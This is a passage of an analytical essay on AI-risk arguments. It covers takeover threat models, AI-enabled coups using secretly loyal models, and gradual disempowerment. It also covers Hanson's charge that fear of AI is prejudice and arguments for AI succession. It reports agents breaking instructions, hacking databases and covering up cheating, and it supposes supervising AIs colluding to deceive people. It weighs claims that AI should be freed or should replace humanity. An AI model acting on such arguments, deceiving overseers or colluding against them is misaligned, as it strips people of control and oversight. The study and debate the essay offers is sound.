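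Joe Carlsmith's "second species" argument needs fewer assumptions about how training works. Humans dominate other animals because they are better at planning, inventing and working together, and the survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on what humans decide. If people build agents that surpass them in these abilities, they will have created something like a second species, and human survival may depend on what those agents decide. The argument shows that humans would then need either good reason to trust the agents or some way to restrain them, neither of which chimpanzees have with humans. It leaves open whether the agents would be hostile.

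In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith broke the worry into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are powerful and plan strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
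| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, the estimates give about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

The argument that AI systems could gain control depends most on the claim that developers will give powerful systems the wrong goals and fail to notice or correct the mistake. Many people who worry more about human dictators also expect AI to become extremely capable. If developers could reliably choose its goals, that capability would serve whoever was in charge, and because power is useful, AI would serve them better by gaining it. Carlsmith is just as unsure whether misaligned systems could overpower everyone, but that depends largely on how far ahead the systems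 are and how well people defend themselves.

A critic can accept that power is useful for most goals and still deny that AI systems will try to seize it. A system whose only goal is to finish today's task within the rules gains nothing from overthrowing a government, and even an ambitious system might prefer a safe, modest success to a rebellion that could fail. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* adds that there is little evidence of AI agents acting of their own volition, even in the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI.

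Defenders of the argument can reply that it does not depend on volition or consciousness. A chess program has neither, yet it will take an opponent's queen if that helps it win. Breakthrough Journal accepts that the agents broke instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating. But this reply does not fully answer the objection, because cheating for a better score is a much narrower aim than controlling the world. The introduction to the lectures by Christiano acknowledges that the agents neither treated humans as obstacles nor aimed at a complete takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that more capable systems will go on to seek such control. The evidence supports treating this as a serious possibility, but it does not support their near-certainty.

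### Fragility of value

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay, that the future will contain almost nothing worth having unless its rulers inherit human values in detail. On this view, it would not be enough for AI systems that took control to want roughly what people want. One of his examples is boredom. A mind that shared every human value except the desire for variety might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

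The argument has two premises. The first is that a good future needs many ingredients at once, such as happiness, freedom, friendship, discovery and variety. The second is that a powerful system that gives no weight to one of these will give up all of it for the slightest gain in the others. If the future is worth little without that ingredient, the result is close to worthless even though the system got nearly everything else right.

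Suppose a good future needs ten ingredients, variety among them, and its value is the product of the shares of resources each one receives. The best division gives each ingredient 10 per cent. If an AI system left out variety, that share would be zero, and so would the value of the whole future. If the system included all ten but gave one of them 12 per cent, taking the extra evenly from the rest, only about 2 per cent of the value would be lost. Leaving an ingredient out is therefore much worse than weighting it slightly wrongly. But if more happiness could make up for less variety, even leaving variety out might reduce the value only a little.

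Carlsmith raises another difficulty in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), one of his essays on otherness and control. People's values also differ from one another, and might differ more if each person reflected for a very long time and then reshaped the universe to fit their conclusions. If small differences can ruin the future, most futures under human control might also be nearly worthless by the standards of everyone except those in charge. A defender of the fragility argument can answer that humans share a biology and much of their upbringing, so they are less likely than an AI to lack an entire component of human values. That is plausible, but it makes the fragility of value a matter of degree.

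MacAskill has low expectations for most futures in which humanity survives, which is close to this gloomier conclusion. Someone who doubts that value is fragile can still fear a takeover, since it might kill everyone alive and would at least end human self-government. The fragility of value matters more for judging what would be lost over the following millions of years.

### Seizure of power by a few people

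Reliable alignment would prevent the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but somebody would still have to give the AI systems their orders. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, set out the danger in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), written for an organisation that advises people on careers. Her argument can be put like this:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to fight, administer and produce for them, and these people could refuse.
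2. AI will be able to do most of this work.
3. The AI systems will obey whoever controls them, and the most capable systems may be in very few hands.
4. Existing laws and institutions may not stop people who no longer need anyone's cooperation.

A handful of people could then make all the important decisions about the future and choose the values that their AI systems would keep enforcing.

The need for cooperation limits even brutal governments. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can deliberately lose paperwork, and workers can strike. Large projects also require people to believe that the work is at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Hadshar puts Amazon's workforce at 1.5 million. Someone with enough capable AI could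 attempt a project of that size without persuading people to work on it.

Political scientists often model a coup as a coordination problem. An officer asked to join wants to be on the winning side, so he tries to guess what the other officers will do. If he sees some of them refuse, he is more likely to refuse too, and the plot may collapse within hours. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on LessWrong, explains that democracies make refusal more likely through professional norms, the widely recognised legitimacy of elected government, and offices that can each block an order. These protections all depend on the plotter needing many people. If he commands 10,000 copies of an AI system that always obeys him, they will all carry out his orders without waiting to see what the others do.

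The same change would weaken the economic reasons for treating people well. Healthy and educated citizens do more productive work and pay more tax, so even a selfish government has some reason to look after them. If AI companies funded most of the state, that reason would largely disappear. Elections might continue, but people could do little if the winner ignored them, because they would have no labour to withhold and no chance of defeating an automated army.

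Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try to use AI to seize power. It identifies three things that would help them: AI workforces that are loyal to a leader instead of to the law or the institution, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access for a few people to the most dangerous capabilities.

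Hadshar describes three ways AI could lead to a coup. A head of state might order military AI that puts his commands above the constitution. An AI company might train a model to be secretly loyal to its chief executive, and that model might pass the same loyalty on to later models, including some that the army buys. Or someone with a large lead in hacking might take control of many military systems at once. A coup might not take a large force, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

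A few people could gain control without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines American elections in which the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment out of public view. Voters accept this because they are getting rich. Her written profile describes a similar scenario in which a fictional company, Apex AI, supplies a government council's AI advisers. The advisers favour Apex too subtly for less advanced models to detect, so the company's executives never need to seize power openly.

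Hadshar acknowledges that controlling one government is still far from controlling the future, and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Nearly everyone who is powerful now would lose from a coup, and they have armies, courts and companies of their own. AI may also benefit ordinary citizens. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but finds that it also helps activists organise, resist and expose corruption. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) describes a hopeful scenario in which cheap AI lets any voter check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements.

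Hadshar answers that people can resist only if they understand what is happening in time. Secrecy, biased AI advice and the speed of events could all keep them from understanding, especially if the plotters have better AI than everyone else. Exposing a corrupt ruler also helps less if he no longer depends on the people who learn of it. The objection remains persuasive for the next few years, while armies still consist of people. It is much stronger when the plotter is a private company, which a government can investigate or shut down, than when the plotter is a head of government who already commands the police and the army.

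### The 23 per cent estimate

The most detailed recent forecast depends largely on the difference between company leaders and heads of government. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 post by the pseudonymous nonplus that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved.

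Most of the risk comes from scenarios that involve a head of government. One of the two largest risks is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already faces few checks on his power at home, so his main obstacle would be other countries. The other is that a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. The company has the technology, and the head of government controls the agencies that would normally restrain the company.

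Routes that involve only an AI company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, or roughly a third of the total. The figure is not higher mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which, according to nonplus, can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The objection that existing powers would defend themselves therefore counts much more against these plots than against the others. The figure should rise if governments could not tell what their AI companies were doing, or had come to depend on those companies' systems for their own security.

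The 23 per cent is the chance that this will happen if superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. Someone who gave superintelligence an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50 per cent chance of being solved if it did, would put the overall chance at about 9 per cent (0.23 × 0.8 × 0.5). Worlds in which alignment fails would have their own dangers, which the 23 per cent does not measure.

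The numbers rest almost entirely on the judgement of the author, nonplus, who gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model. The model's inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates. Breaking the question into routes can make the reasoning easier to criticise, since a reader who disagrees about how watchful governments are can change that part. It can't provide evidence about how often people with superintelligent AI seize power, because nobody has ever had such AI.

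Other people's guesses vary widely. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another LessWrong post, gives a more than 50 per cent chance that the current path leads by default to stable autocracy. Its author relies partly on a simulation of how quickly AI displaces workers, and expects to be wrong in specific ways. This estimate does not directly conflict with the 23 per cent figure, because an autocracy might have more than 25 people in charge. In *New 80k problem profile*, the announcement of her article, Hadshar reports that specialists also disagree about the source of the danger. Some worry most about company heads, some about heads of state, and others about economic forces that could empower a few people who never set out to rule. For now, the 23 per cent figure is best read as a sign that at least one careful writer finds the danger substantial, and the ranking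 of the routes is more informative than the total.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if AI improves steadily and no AI system ever sets out to seize power. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought to function.
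2. Competition will push companies, governments and individuals to replace people with AI.
3. As they do so, the systems will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them.
4. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so losses in one will speed up losses in the others.

They conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to it, and might die out.

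Most people influence what the economy produces by spending money they earn from work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. Thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew coffee because shoppers will pay for it, and shoppers have money mainly because someone pays for their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, most people will no longer earn money from wages, and producers will lose their reason to care what those people want.

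Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms would find it hard to hold back from replacing workers with AI, because it can be copied in moments, works without rest and is subject to little of the regulation that applies to employees. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may also lose business to one that does not. Students and employers may stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, leaving fewer people able to compete with it.

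A society losing jobs to AI might ask the state to tax AI profits or protect some jobs. But a state that depends on those taxes has more reason to listen to the companies that pay them than to citizens. The companies can also spend part of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. As AI produces more of the news and entertainment, and perhaps becomes many people's closest companion, it gains influence over what they consider normal. If voters and officials then accept looser rules, companies replace more workers, and the cycle repeats with the public in a weaker position.

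The milder outcome is much like the comfortable loss of control that Hanson describes. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of the world's wealth and AI systems direct the rest. If the wealth people direct grows by 3 per cent a year and the wealth AI systems direct grows by 10 per cent, then after 50 years people would be more than four times as rich but direct only about a quarter of all wealth. After a century, they would be about 19 times as rich and direct just over 1 per cent. In the harsher outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford basic necessities.

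One objection is that people own the companies, elect the governments and could have aligned AI systems advising them. If these trends threatened everyone, those advisers could warn them, and voters could redistribute ownership while they still had the power. Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and another gradual scenario, is that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans gradually lose power. Slower or patchier progress would give institutions longer to adjust.

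Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people can understand a problem and still fail to solve it when anyone who acts alone loses out. A firm that keeps its workers instead of replacing them with AI may go bankrupt, and a country that slows its use of AI may fall behind its rivals. Oil-rich states are a partial comparison. A government funded by oil has less need of its citizens' taxes, and many such governments are undemocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions set up in advance can survive. Norway still needs people to run its economy and army, though, so the comparison can't show what would happen if it didn't need them.

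The paper makes a good case that human influence would shrink if AI became cheaper and better at nearly everything and nobody changed the rules. Its claim that the loss would be permanent is weaker, because permanence would require voters, owners and governments all to fail to act over what might be decades, while each still had some power. Recovery would become much harder once AI also did the work of the police and the army.

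### How solving alignment changes the dangers

AI takeover and the seizure of power by a few people are closely related dangers, though alignment makes the first less likely and may make the second more likely. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* quotes Davidson, who notes that in both cases humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power, for itself in a takeover and for a small group in a coup.

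Alignment can make a coup more attractive. Hadshar points out that a would-be dictator may hesitate to entrust a coup to AI systems that could turn on him. He loses this reason to hesitate once he can trust them completely.

Suppose AI takeover has a 50 per cent chance of happening if alignment remains unsolved, seizure of control by a small group has a 23 per cent chance if alignment is solved, and neither can happen otherwise. If the chance of solving alignment is 50 per cent, the risk of takeover is 25 per cent and the risk of seizure is about 12 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent cuts the risk of takeover to 5 per cent but increases the risk of seizure to about 21 per cent. The combined risk falls from about 37 to 26 per cent, and most of the remaining risk comes from people. If seizure with alignment solved were more likely than takeover with it unsolved, a better chance of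 solving alignment would raise the combined risk.

Control by a misaligned AI and control by a few people may not be equally bad. Someone who believes value is fragile would usually prefer a human ruler, who at least has human values, to a misaligned AI. But a cruel ruler might be worse than an AI whose goals don't involve suffering.

The model is too simple because it treats the dangers as alternatives, when one could increase another. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the seizure, and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time. A developer without rivals would have less reason to neglect safety, but Hadshar warns that the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless.

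The risk therefore depends heavily on whose intentions an AI system follows. A system that always obeys its operator is aligned in the ordinary sense, but it is also ideal for a coup. A system that refuses illegal orders offers some protection against its operator, provided the operator cannot rewrite the law or retrain the system. Some work reduces the risk of a takeover by either people or AI systems. For example, an audit for hidden goals could reveal that a model is secretly loyal to a company's chief executive or that it has a plan of its own.

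Alignment does less to prevent gradual disempowerment, since every AI system could do what its operator wanted while people as a whole lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues consider alignment insufficient for that reason. Gradual disempowerment would also make a later seizure of power easier, because by then few people would hold jobs that let them stop it by refusing to cooperate.

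## The objection that fear of AI is prejudice against unfamiliar minds

Robin Hanson accepts that artificial minds may one day hold most of the world's wealth and power. He doubts this would be much worse than power passing to future humans, whose values will also seem strange to people alive today. He thinks people judge the two cases differently mainly because AI feels foreign.

Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* With more of Hanson's own reasons added, it goes like this:

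1. People fear future AI systems much more than future humans, because they expect AI systems to be more violent and to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. Developers will make AI systems to fill human roles, and law and competition will restrain those systems much as they restrain people. AI will therefore resemble humanity more than people fear.
3. Future humans will differ from present ones more than people admit, even without AI.
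4. The facts therefore don't justify the greater fear of AI, and partiality towards one's own group is the best explanation for it.
5. Partiality of this kind is a bad reason to dominate other minds.

The objection combines factual claims about AI systems and future humans, a diagnosis of partiality, and a moral conclusion about domination. Any of these could be wrong even if the others were right. Fear of AI systems would be justified if they were as alien as Yudkowsky expects, even in people whose fear began as prejudice. If the systems were harmless, the people who feared them might only have made an honest mistake about a new technology. Someone could accept the factual claims and the diagnosis but still think it right to favour humans, as parents favour their own children.

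### Why AI systems might resemble people

In his April 2023 essay for Quillette, Hanson draws on economics to forecast that many competing organisations will supply AI to paying customers under ordinary law. A firm that replaces an accountant, for example, wants a system that can take over the job with the same deadlines, clients and rules. Developers would therefore build systems that think and act roughly as humans do. Developers and customers would in effect choose the systems' values, and they would have good reason to test the systems often because they would suffer most of the harm from any misbehaviour. Hanson grants that an AI system might behave oddly in unusual situations, or deceive people when it could get away with it, but he says people do this too, which is why employers watch them more closely when circumstances change.

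In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a blog post, Hanson predicts that AI values will drift along with human values while AI remains a minority of the economy. Later they would drift with less human influence but keep many legacies of their human origin. If aliens also built AI, he would expect the two kinds of AI to differ about as much as humans now differ from the aliens' biological ancestors.

How close this resemblance is depends on which values count. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports an exchange in which Katja worries that AI systems might want only to make a profit. Robin (apparently Hanson) answers that people already want profit, and Katja replies that people want it as a means to other things, such as being liked. A trading program may behave like a human trader at work without sharing the trader's other concerns, such as family. Competition for jobs gives developers a strong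 reason to copy how people behave at work, but a weaker reason to copy what people ultimately care about.

Hanson also expects peace for a second reason, which would apply even if AI systems cared nothing for people. He says economists don't think kindness is the main reason people rarely steal or rebel. Working adults could kill all the retired people and take their savings, and he doubts that affection is the main thing stopping them. He argues that people obey the law because they fear punishment and disapproval, and he expects the same incentives to work on AI.

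### Why human descendants might not

The claim about future humans assumes that people can adopt very different cultures, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If it did, 20 years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years at today's rate, and many people would live to share the world with descendants who had very different values and more power.

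Hanson sees no reason to assume that such descendants would be gentle. They might deceive their elders, then take their property or even kill them. Even if they were peaceful, they would grow richer and push older generations out of positions of power. Genetic engineering and technology for reading minds could change people further. He also thinks careful reasoning has only modestly influenced how human values have changed, so he doesn't expect later generations to hold the views that people today would reach on reflection.

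Hanson reports that when he asks people why they worry more about AI than about future humans, most presume that humans will still share far more of their values, but can't say much about why. He asks them how sure they are that rapidly changing descendants wouldn't kill earlier generations. The question is fair, but large cultural differences are not enough to support his comparison. Descendants might have an unrecognisable religion, family life and politics and still be unwilling to kill their grandparents. For the comparison to hold, the changes must reach the values that govern how people treat one another. Hanson expects they could, because he doubts that any fixed human core would stop them.

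### The diagnosis of partiality

Hanson looked for a psychological explanation partly because discussion seemed to bring people no closer together. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* cites a study by the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median estimate was 3.9 per cent among the experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. Hanson had heard a rumour that the study covered four dangers, and that AI was the only one on which long discussion failed to close the gap. This matched his own experience, and he recorded about a dozen hour-long conversations on the subject.

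Hanson came to think that people differ mainly in how strongly they see humans as "us" and AI as "them". People who are partial to their own race or gender, he says, tend to think worse of outsiders' motives and to believe that each group has a fixed essence. He finds a similar pattern among people who worry about AI. They tend to believe that human values will change slowly and stay near a permanent core, and that goodwill does more than law to keep the peace. They also tend to see AI systems as selfish, deceptive and much like one another. Hanson thinks partiality explains why these opinions go together, which would otherwise be puzzling.

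A less puzzling explanation is that most of these opinions are reasons to fear AI. Someone who believes that goodwill keeps society peaceful has more cause to worry about minds that may lack it, whether or not they dislike machines. Hanson allows that seeing differences can lead to partiality, and that partiality can lead people to see differences. He could not separate the two from his conversations, and he gives no measurements of how closely the opinions go together.

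Hanson explains where this partiality comes from in another post, *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*. Unfamiliar creatures are harder to predict, so wariness often makes sense, and natural selection has often favoured similar creatures that side with one another. Selection also strongly favours creatures that help their descendants, including very different ones, but few of our ancestors could do much for anyone beyond their great-grandchildren. People therefore evolved a strong instinct to oppose strange rivals, but no comparable instinct to help strange descendants. Hanson thinks AI triggers the instinct against rivals by mistake.

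AI could be dangerous even if fear of it is prejudice against unfamiliar minds. Hanson explains his own attitude in a similar way, writing that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of unusual styles of thought, but that this doesn't obviously make him wrong. The people he criticises could say the same about their instincts.

### Mind children and tolerance

Hanson calls AI systems our "mind children", an idea he credits to the AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky, and he means it almost literally. His second essay for Quillette defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of that person shape their own behaviour and that of their descendants. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he argues that in humans most have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems a share of that culture, including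 laughter, friendship, art, markets, law and democracy. If these systems pass it on to the AI they help to build, they will carry on human genes in Hanson's sense, and he concludes that they are our descendants.

Hanson compares AI with the settlement of space. Someone might want to forbid anyone to leave Earth because space is so large that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might kill everyone who had stayed behind. Once there were people in space, those on Earth might have reason to take their own side. But while nobody has left, the future inhabitants of space and of Earth are equally the descendants of present people. He thinks AI is likewise an expansion of humanity, into a space of possible minds of which human minds are only a small part.

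Even if AI systems are humanity's descendants, they may not treat people well. An AI system could learn jokes, bargaining and law from people without coming to care about them. The comparison with children is therefore reassuring only to the extent that AI systems are likely to share the values that matter.

Hanson makes a separate moral appeal to the many readers who don't care what natural selection favours. *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* argues that few moral thinkers would approve of acting on a raw fear of others whose only offence is that they might one day be different. Most people say they disapprove of treating groups with suspicion and hostility, even when the victims are animals. In Quillette, Hanson writes that over the last few centuries people have usually done better by trading with their enemies than by trying to control or isolate them. He compares the demand for complete alignment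 to slavery and mind control.

This appeal is strongest for an AI system that has interests of its own and has done no harm. Hanson declines to say when AI might change from a powerful tool into a conscious agent, because he thinks the answer makes little difference to his analysis. That may be true of the economics, but the answer matters greatly to the moral appeal, because controlling a tool that has no interests does not wrong it.

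### What it would cost to free AI

Hanson also argues that people would gain little from keeping AI systems as slaves. Suppose an hour of an AI system's work sells for $1.00, and the hardware and electricity for that hour cost 95 cents. The system's owner makes five cents. If the system were freed, it would keep the five cents but still pay 95 cents to whoever owned the hardware and power supply, so their income would barely change.

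The profit is so small because AI is easy to copy. If the same work sold for $2.00, running many more copies would be profitable, and competition between them would push the price back down towards the cost of running them. In Hanson's terms, AI wages would stay near subsistence. Human wages can stay well above subsistence because people multiply much more slowly.

Freeing AI might cost nothing if free systems were better motivated. Enslaving systems that could resent it would give them a reason to revolt and could damage relations with them for generations. Hanson therefore thinks the main danger of a slave revolt comes from people who might be too frightened to free AI.

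The argument depends on competition. If one company controlled the best system and limited the number of copies, an hour of its work might sell for $1.00 but cost 20 cents to provide. Owning the system would then be worth 80 cents an hour, so freeing it would be expensive. The argument also reassures only people with property. Hanson points out that almost no one today owns AI or the hardware, energy, patents and land it needs.

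### The fears Hanson accepts

Hanson thinks it is reasonable to fear that AI could suddenly take over most jobs. People who didn't own assets that AI made valuable would lose their wages and most of their wealth, and without enough charity most humans might starve. He doesn't think a sudden change is the most likely course, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. A government could tax local AI to pay everyone a basic income, but the new industries might be in other countries. Hanson would prefer people, or benefactors acting for them, to buy insurance in advance. It would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs, and the money would come from a worldwide portfolio of the assets that AI had made valuable.

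He also accepts that AI systems could harm the organisations that use them, much as managers sometimes steal from a firm's owners or military officers sometimes overthrow a government. He thinks such failures would usually do little damage to the rest of the world. Where outsiders stood to lose more than the organisation, he would extend liability law and perhaps make insurance compulsory. He thinks a coalition that includes AI systems could seize property violently, but that humans alone could too.

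Power could also pass to AI systems peacefully as they grow richer, partly through agency rents, the extra benefits that agents can take when their employers cannot see exactly what they are doing. An AI system managing a business that its owners did not understand might take such rents, and the owners would have to offer it incentives to behave, as they do with human managers. Some people fear that these rents would grow with the gap in intelligence between AI systems and their owners, but Hanson says economists have so far found no support for that. He also thinks the transfer of power could happen quickly, since an economy run by AI might fit thousands of years' worth of change into one human lifetime.

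Hanson has less sympathy for other fears. Armies and police may use AI for surveillance and weapons, and endless change may take civilisation somewhere nobody wants, but he doesn't think AI is the fundamental problem in either case. Persuasive AI doesn't trouble him much, because teams of advertisers have outmatched individuals for decades, and people cope by listening to competing persuaders and trusting other teams to advise them. Many of the remaining fears assume that AI will be cheaper and more capable than people. Hanson expects that copies of human brains running on computers might stay cheaper than AI at many important tasks, which would reassure people who regard such copies as human.

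Hanson is most dismissive of "foom". Panickssery (2023), in a forum post that excerpts *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, quotes him as putting its probability at much less than one per cent. He argues that too many unlikely things would have to happen together. One system would have to find a way to improve itself far faster than any earlier method, and the method would have to work on a very wide range of tasks and keep working through enormous gains. The system would also have to turn from a tool into an agent and change its goals radically, without its owners noticing. If each of these six conditions had a 40 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all six would be about 0.4 per cent; at 80 per cent each, it would be about 26 per cent. Hanson's low estimate therefore depends on how well past technology, which has mostly advanced in small steps, predicts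 the future of AI.

In 2023 he also thought AI was at least decades away from being able to replace humans at most job tasks. AI has advanced quickly since then, so that forecast looks less secure, but his claims about resemblance and partiality don't depend on it. Even then he was willing to support some inexpensive precautions besides the insurance against sudden job losses, namely legal liability for foom and a requirement that developers train AI within secure operating systems.

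### Whether AI systems would unite

People who fear an AI takeover often speak of "the AIs" as a single party. In a January 2024 comment on Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Carlsmith had overlooked Hanson's objection to grouping AIs this way. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they don't see themselves as a group and because joining such a movement would do little for the different things they want. Barnett thinks AI systems will be just as divided, and that future struggles for power will probably not be between all AIs and all humans.

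If he is right, AI systems would find plotting hard for the same reason people do. A plotter has to tell others about the plan, and any of them might disapprove and expose it. Suppose each recruit independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot with ten recruits then has about an 82 per cent chance of staying secret, and a plot with 100 has about a 13 per cent chance. People could also use some AI systems to catch others. A system trained to detect deception would have no reason to protect another system just because both were AI.

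Barnett extends the argument to copies of the same model. He criticises a takeover story by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, for using the name "Alex" both for one copy of a model and for all the copies together. Copies are the hardest case for his argument, though, because the chance of exposure rises so quickly only if recruits decide independently. If every copy reacts the same way to a proposal, telling 100 of them is hardly riskier than telling one. Copies of one model may differ much less than clever people, who have different upbringings and ambitions.

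Barnett expects some AI systems to become much better at coordinating with one another than people are. He thinks this ability will grow gradually, so people will see power becoming more concentrated and have time to respond. He also expects that most AI systems, even powerful ones, will be better off working within the law than going to war.

How much the argument helps depends on how people might lose control.

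| Route to losing control | Does it need AI systems to unite? |
|---|---|
| One AI system improves so fast that it overpowers everyone | No. It acts alone, though it must also defeat every other AI system |
| Many copies of a model, spread through the economy, turn on people together | Yes |
| AI systems that supervise other AI systems help them deceive people | Yes, at least the supervisors and the systems they check |
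| A coalition seizes most of the world's property | Partly. It needs enough members to win, and some could be human |
| A ruler or company head stages a coup with obedient AI | No. The systems only have to follow the same person's orders |
| People gradually lose influence as AI replaces them | No. Each firm or government can act separately |

### The case for artificial successors

Hanson mostly asks people to tolerate their artificial descendants. Some writers make the stronger claim that artificial successors could have as good a claim on the future as biological ones, or a better one. Their arguments differ, since some predict that AI will succeed humanity, some accept it and some want it to happen.

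Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that machines would displace humanity, and he regarded them as humanity's offspring. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, considers succession inevitable. He gave four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no government or consensus unites humanity, so nobody can decide the matter for everyone; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton counts humans enhanced by AI among the possible successors, so his conclusion doesn't require that humanity disappear.

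Yudkowsky and Soares could accept much of this reasoning, but they foresee extinction, while Sutton thinks people should be proud. He sees AI as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life. Living things reproduce without understanding how their minds work, but designers of AI could understand the minds they make and change them deliberately. In the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing this step with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. NUS News reports that he called the outcome an "unalloyed good".

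Sutton was more careful with Patel, conceding that some forms of succession would be bad and that change should be voluntary. He needed that caution, because something can be inevitable without being good. His better moral arguments don't depend on inevitability. He told Patel that humans should not feel entitled to the future merely because they were here first, and that people who try to impose their own vision of it will come into conflict. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves.

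Barnett's reasons have more to do with people who are already alive. He has said he feels much more loyalty to them than to the human species, which includes people not yet born. He thinks faster AI progress could bring medical advances in time to save some people who would otherwise die of old age, and that giving AI systems legal autonomy would probably benefit people too. He acknowledges that there may be a trade-off between speed and safety. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he describes himself as more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

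In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that making such beings could give human lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after present people have died. This argument for adding artificial offspring to the world would hold even if humans kept having children of their own.

The philosopher Derek Shiller goes furthest in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, arguing that humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives. He assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and age-related decline.

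Shiller starts from a principle that many people accept, that it is wrong to gain a little for ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. The principle applies even when our choice also determines who will be born. A policy that worsens the climate, for example, may lead to different people being born. They can't complain that the policy made them worse off, since without it they would never have lived. If the policy is still wrong, he argues, it must be because it leads to lower well-being overall. But then we should have a similar reason to choose higher well-being when it requires comparatively little sacrifice from us.

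Suppose the Earth's resources could support either 10 billion humans with an average well-being of 50 or 20 billion artificial beings with an average of 90. The artificial population would have higher average and total well-being, so Shiller doesn't need to settle which measure matters. He concludes that once such beings are possible, people should gradually stop having biological children and leave the resources to the artificial beings.

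He says that nobody should force the change on people or kill anyone, and that each generation could be smaller than the one before. He thinks this would be the "good and decent" thing to do, but he does not claim that people have a duty to do it, and he thinks a right to reproduce may entitle them to refuse.

Shiller responds to three reasons for keeping humanity. The first is that imperfections make life richer. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings the most valuable imperfections, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. The second is that medicine could perfect human beings. Shiller thinks this would probably be harder than designing new beings, and that human bodies would still need a great deal of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller argues that artificial beings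 could be far more varied, and that a few small human communities could preserve the species.

Shiller accepts that a reader might take such an unwelcome conclusion as evidence that one of his assumptions is false. The easiest assumption to doubt is that people could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. If they wrongly judged that machines were conscious, they would have given up the future to machines with no well-being.

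Shiller's argument offers little support to anyone who would welcome whatever AI takes over. He assumes that people can choose their successors' character, but choosing it requires much of the control over AI that Hanson regards as oppressive. AI systems that seized power by force would not meet Shiller's conditions, and his argument gives no reason to think that their lives would be better than the human lives they replaced.

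## Replies to the charge of prejudice

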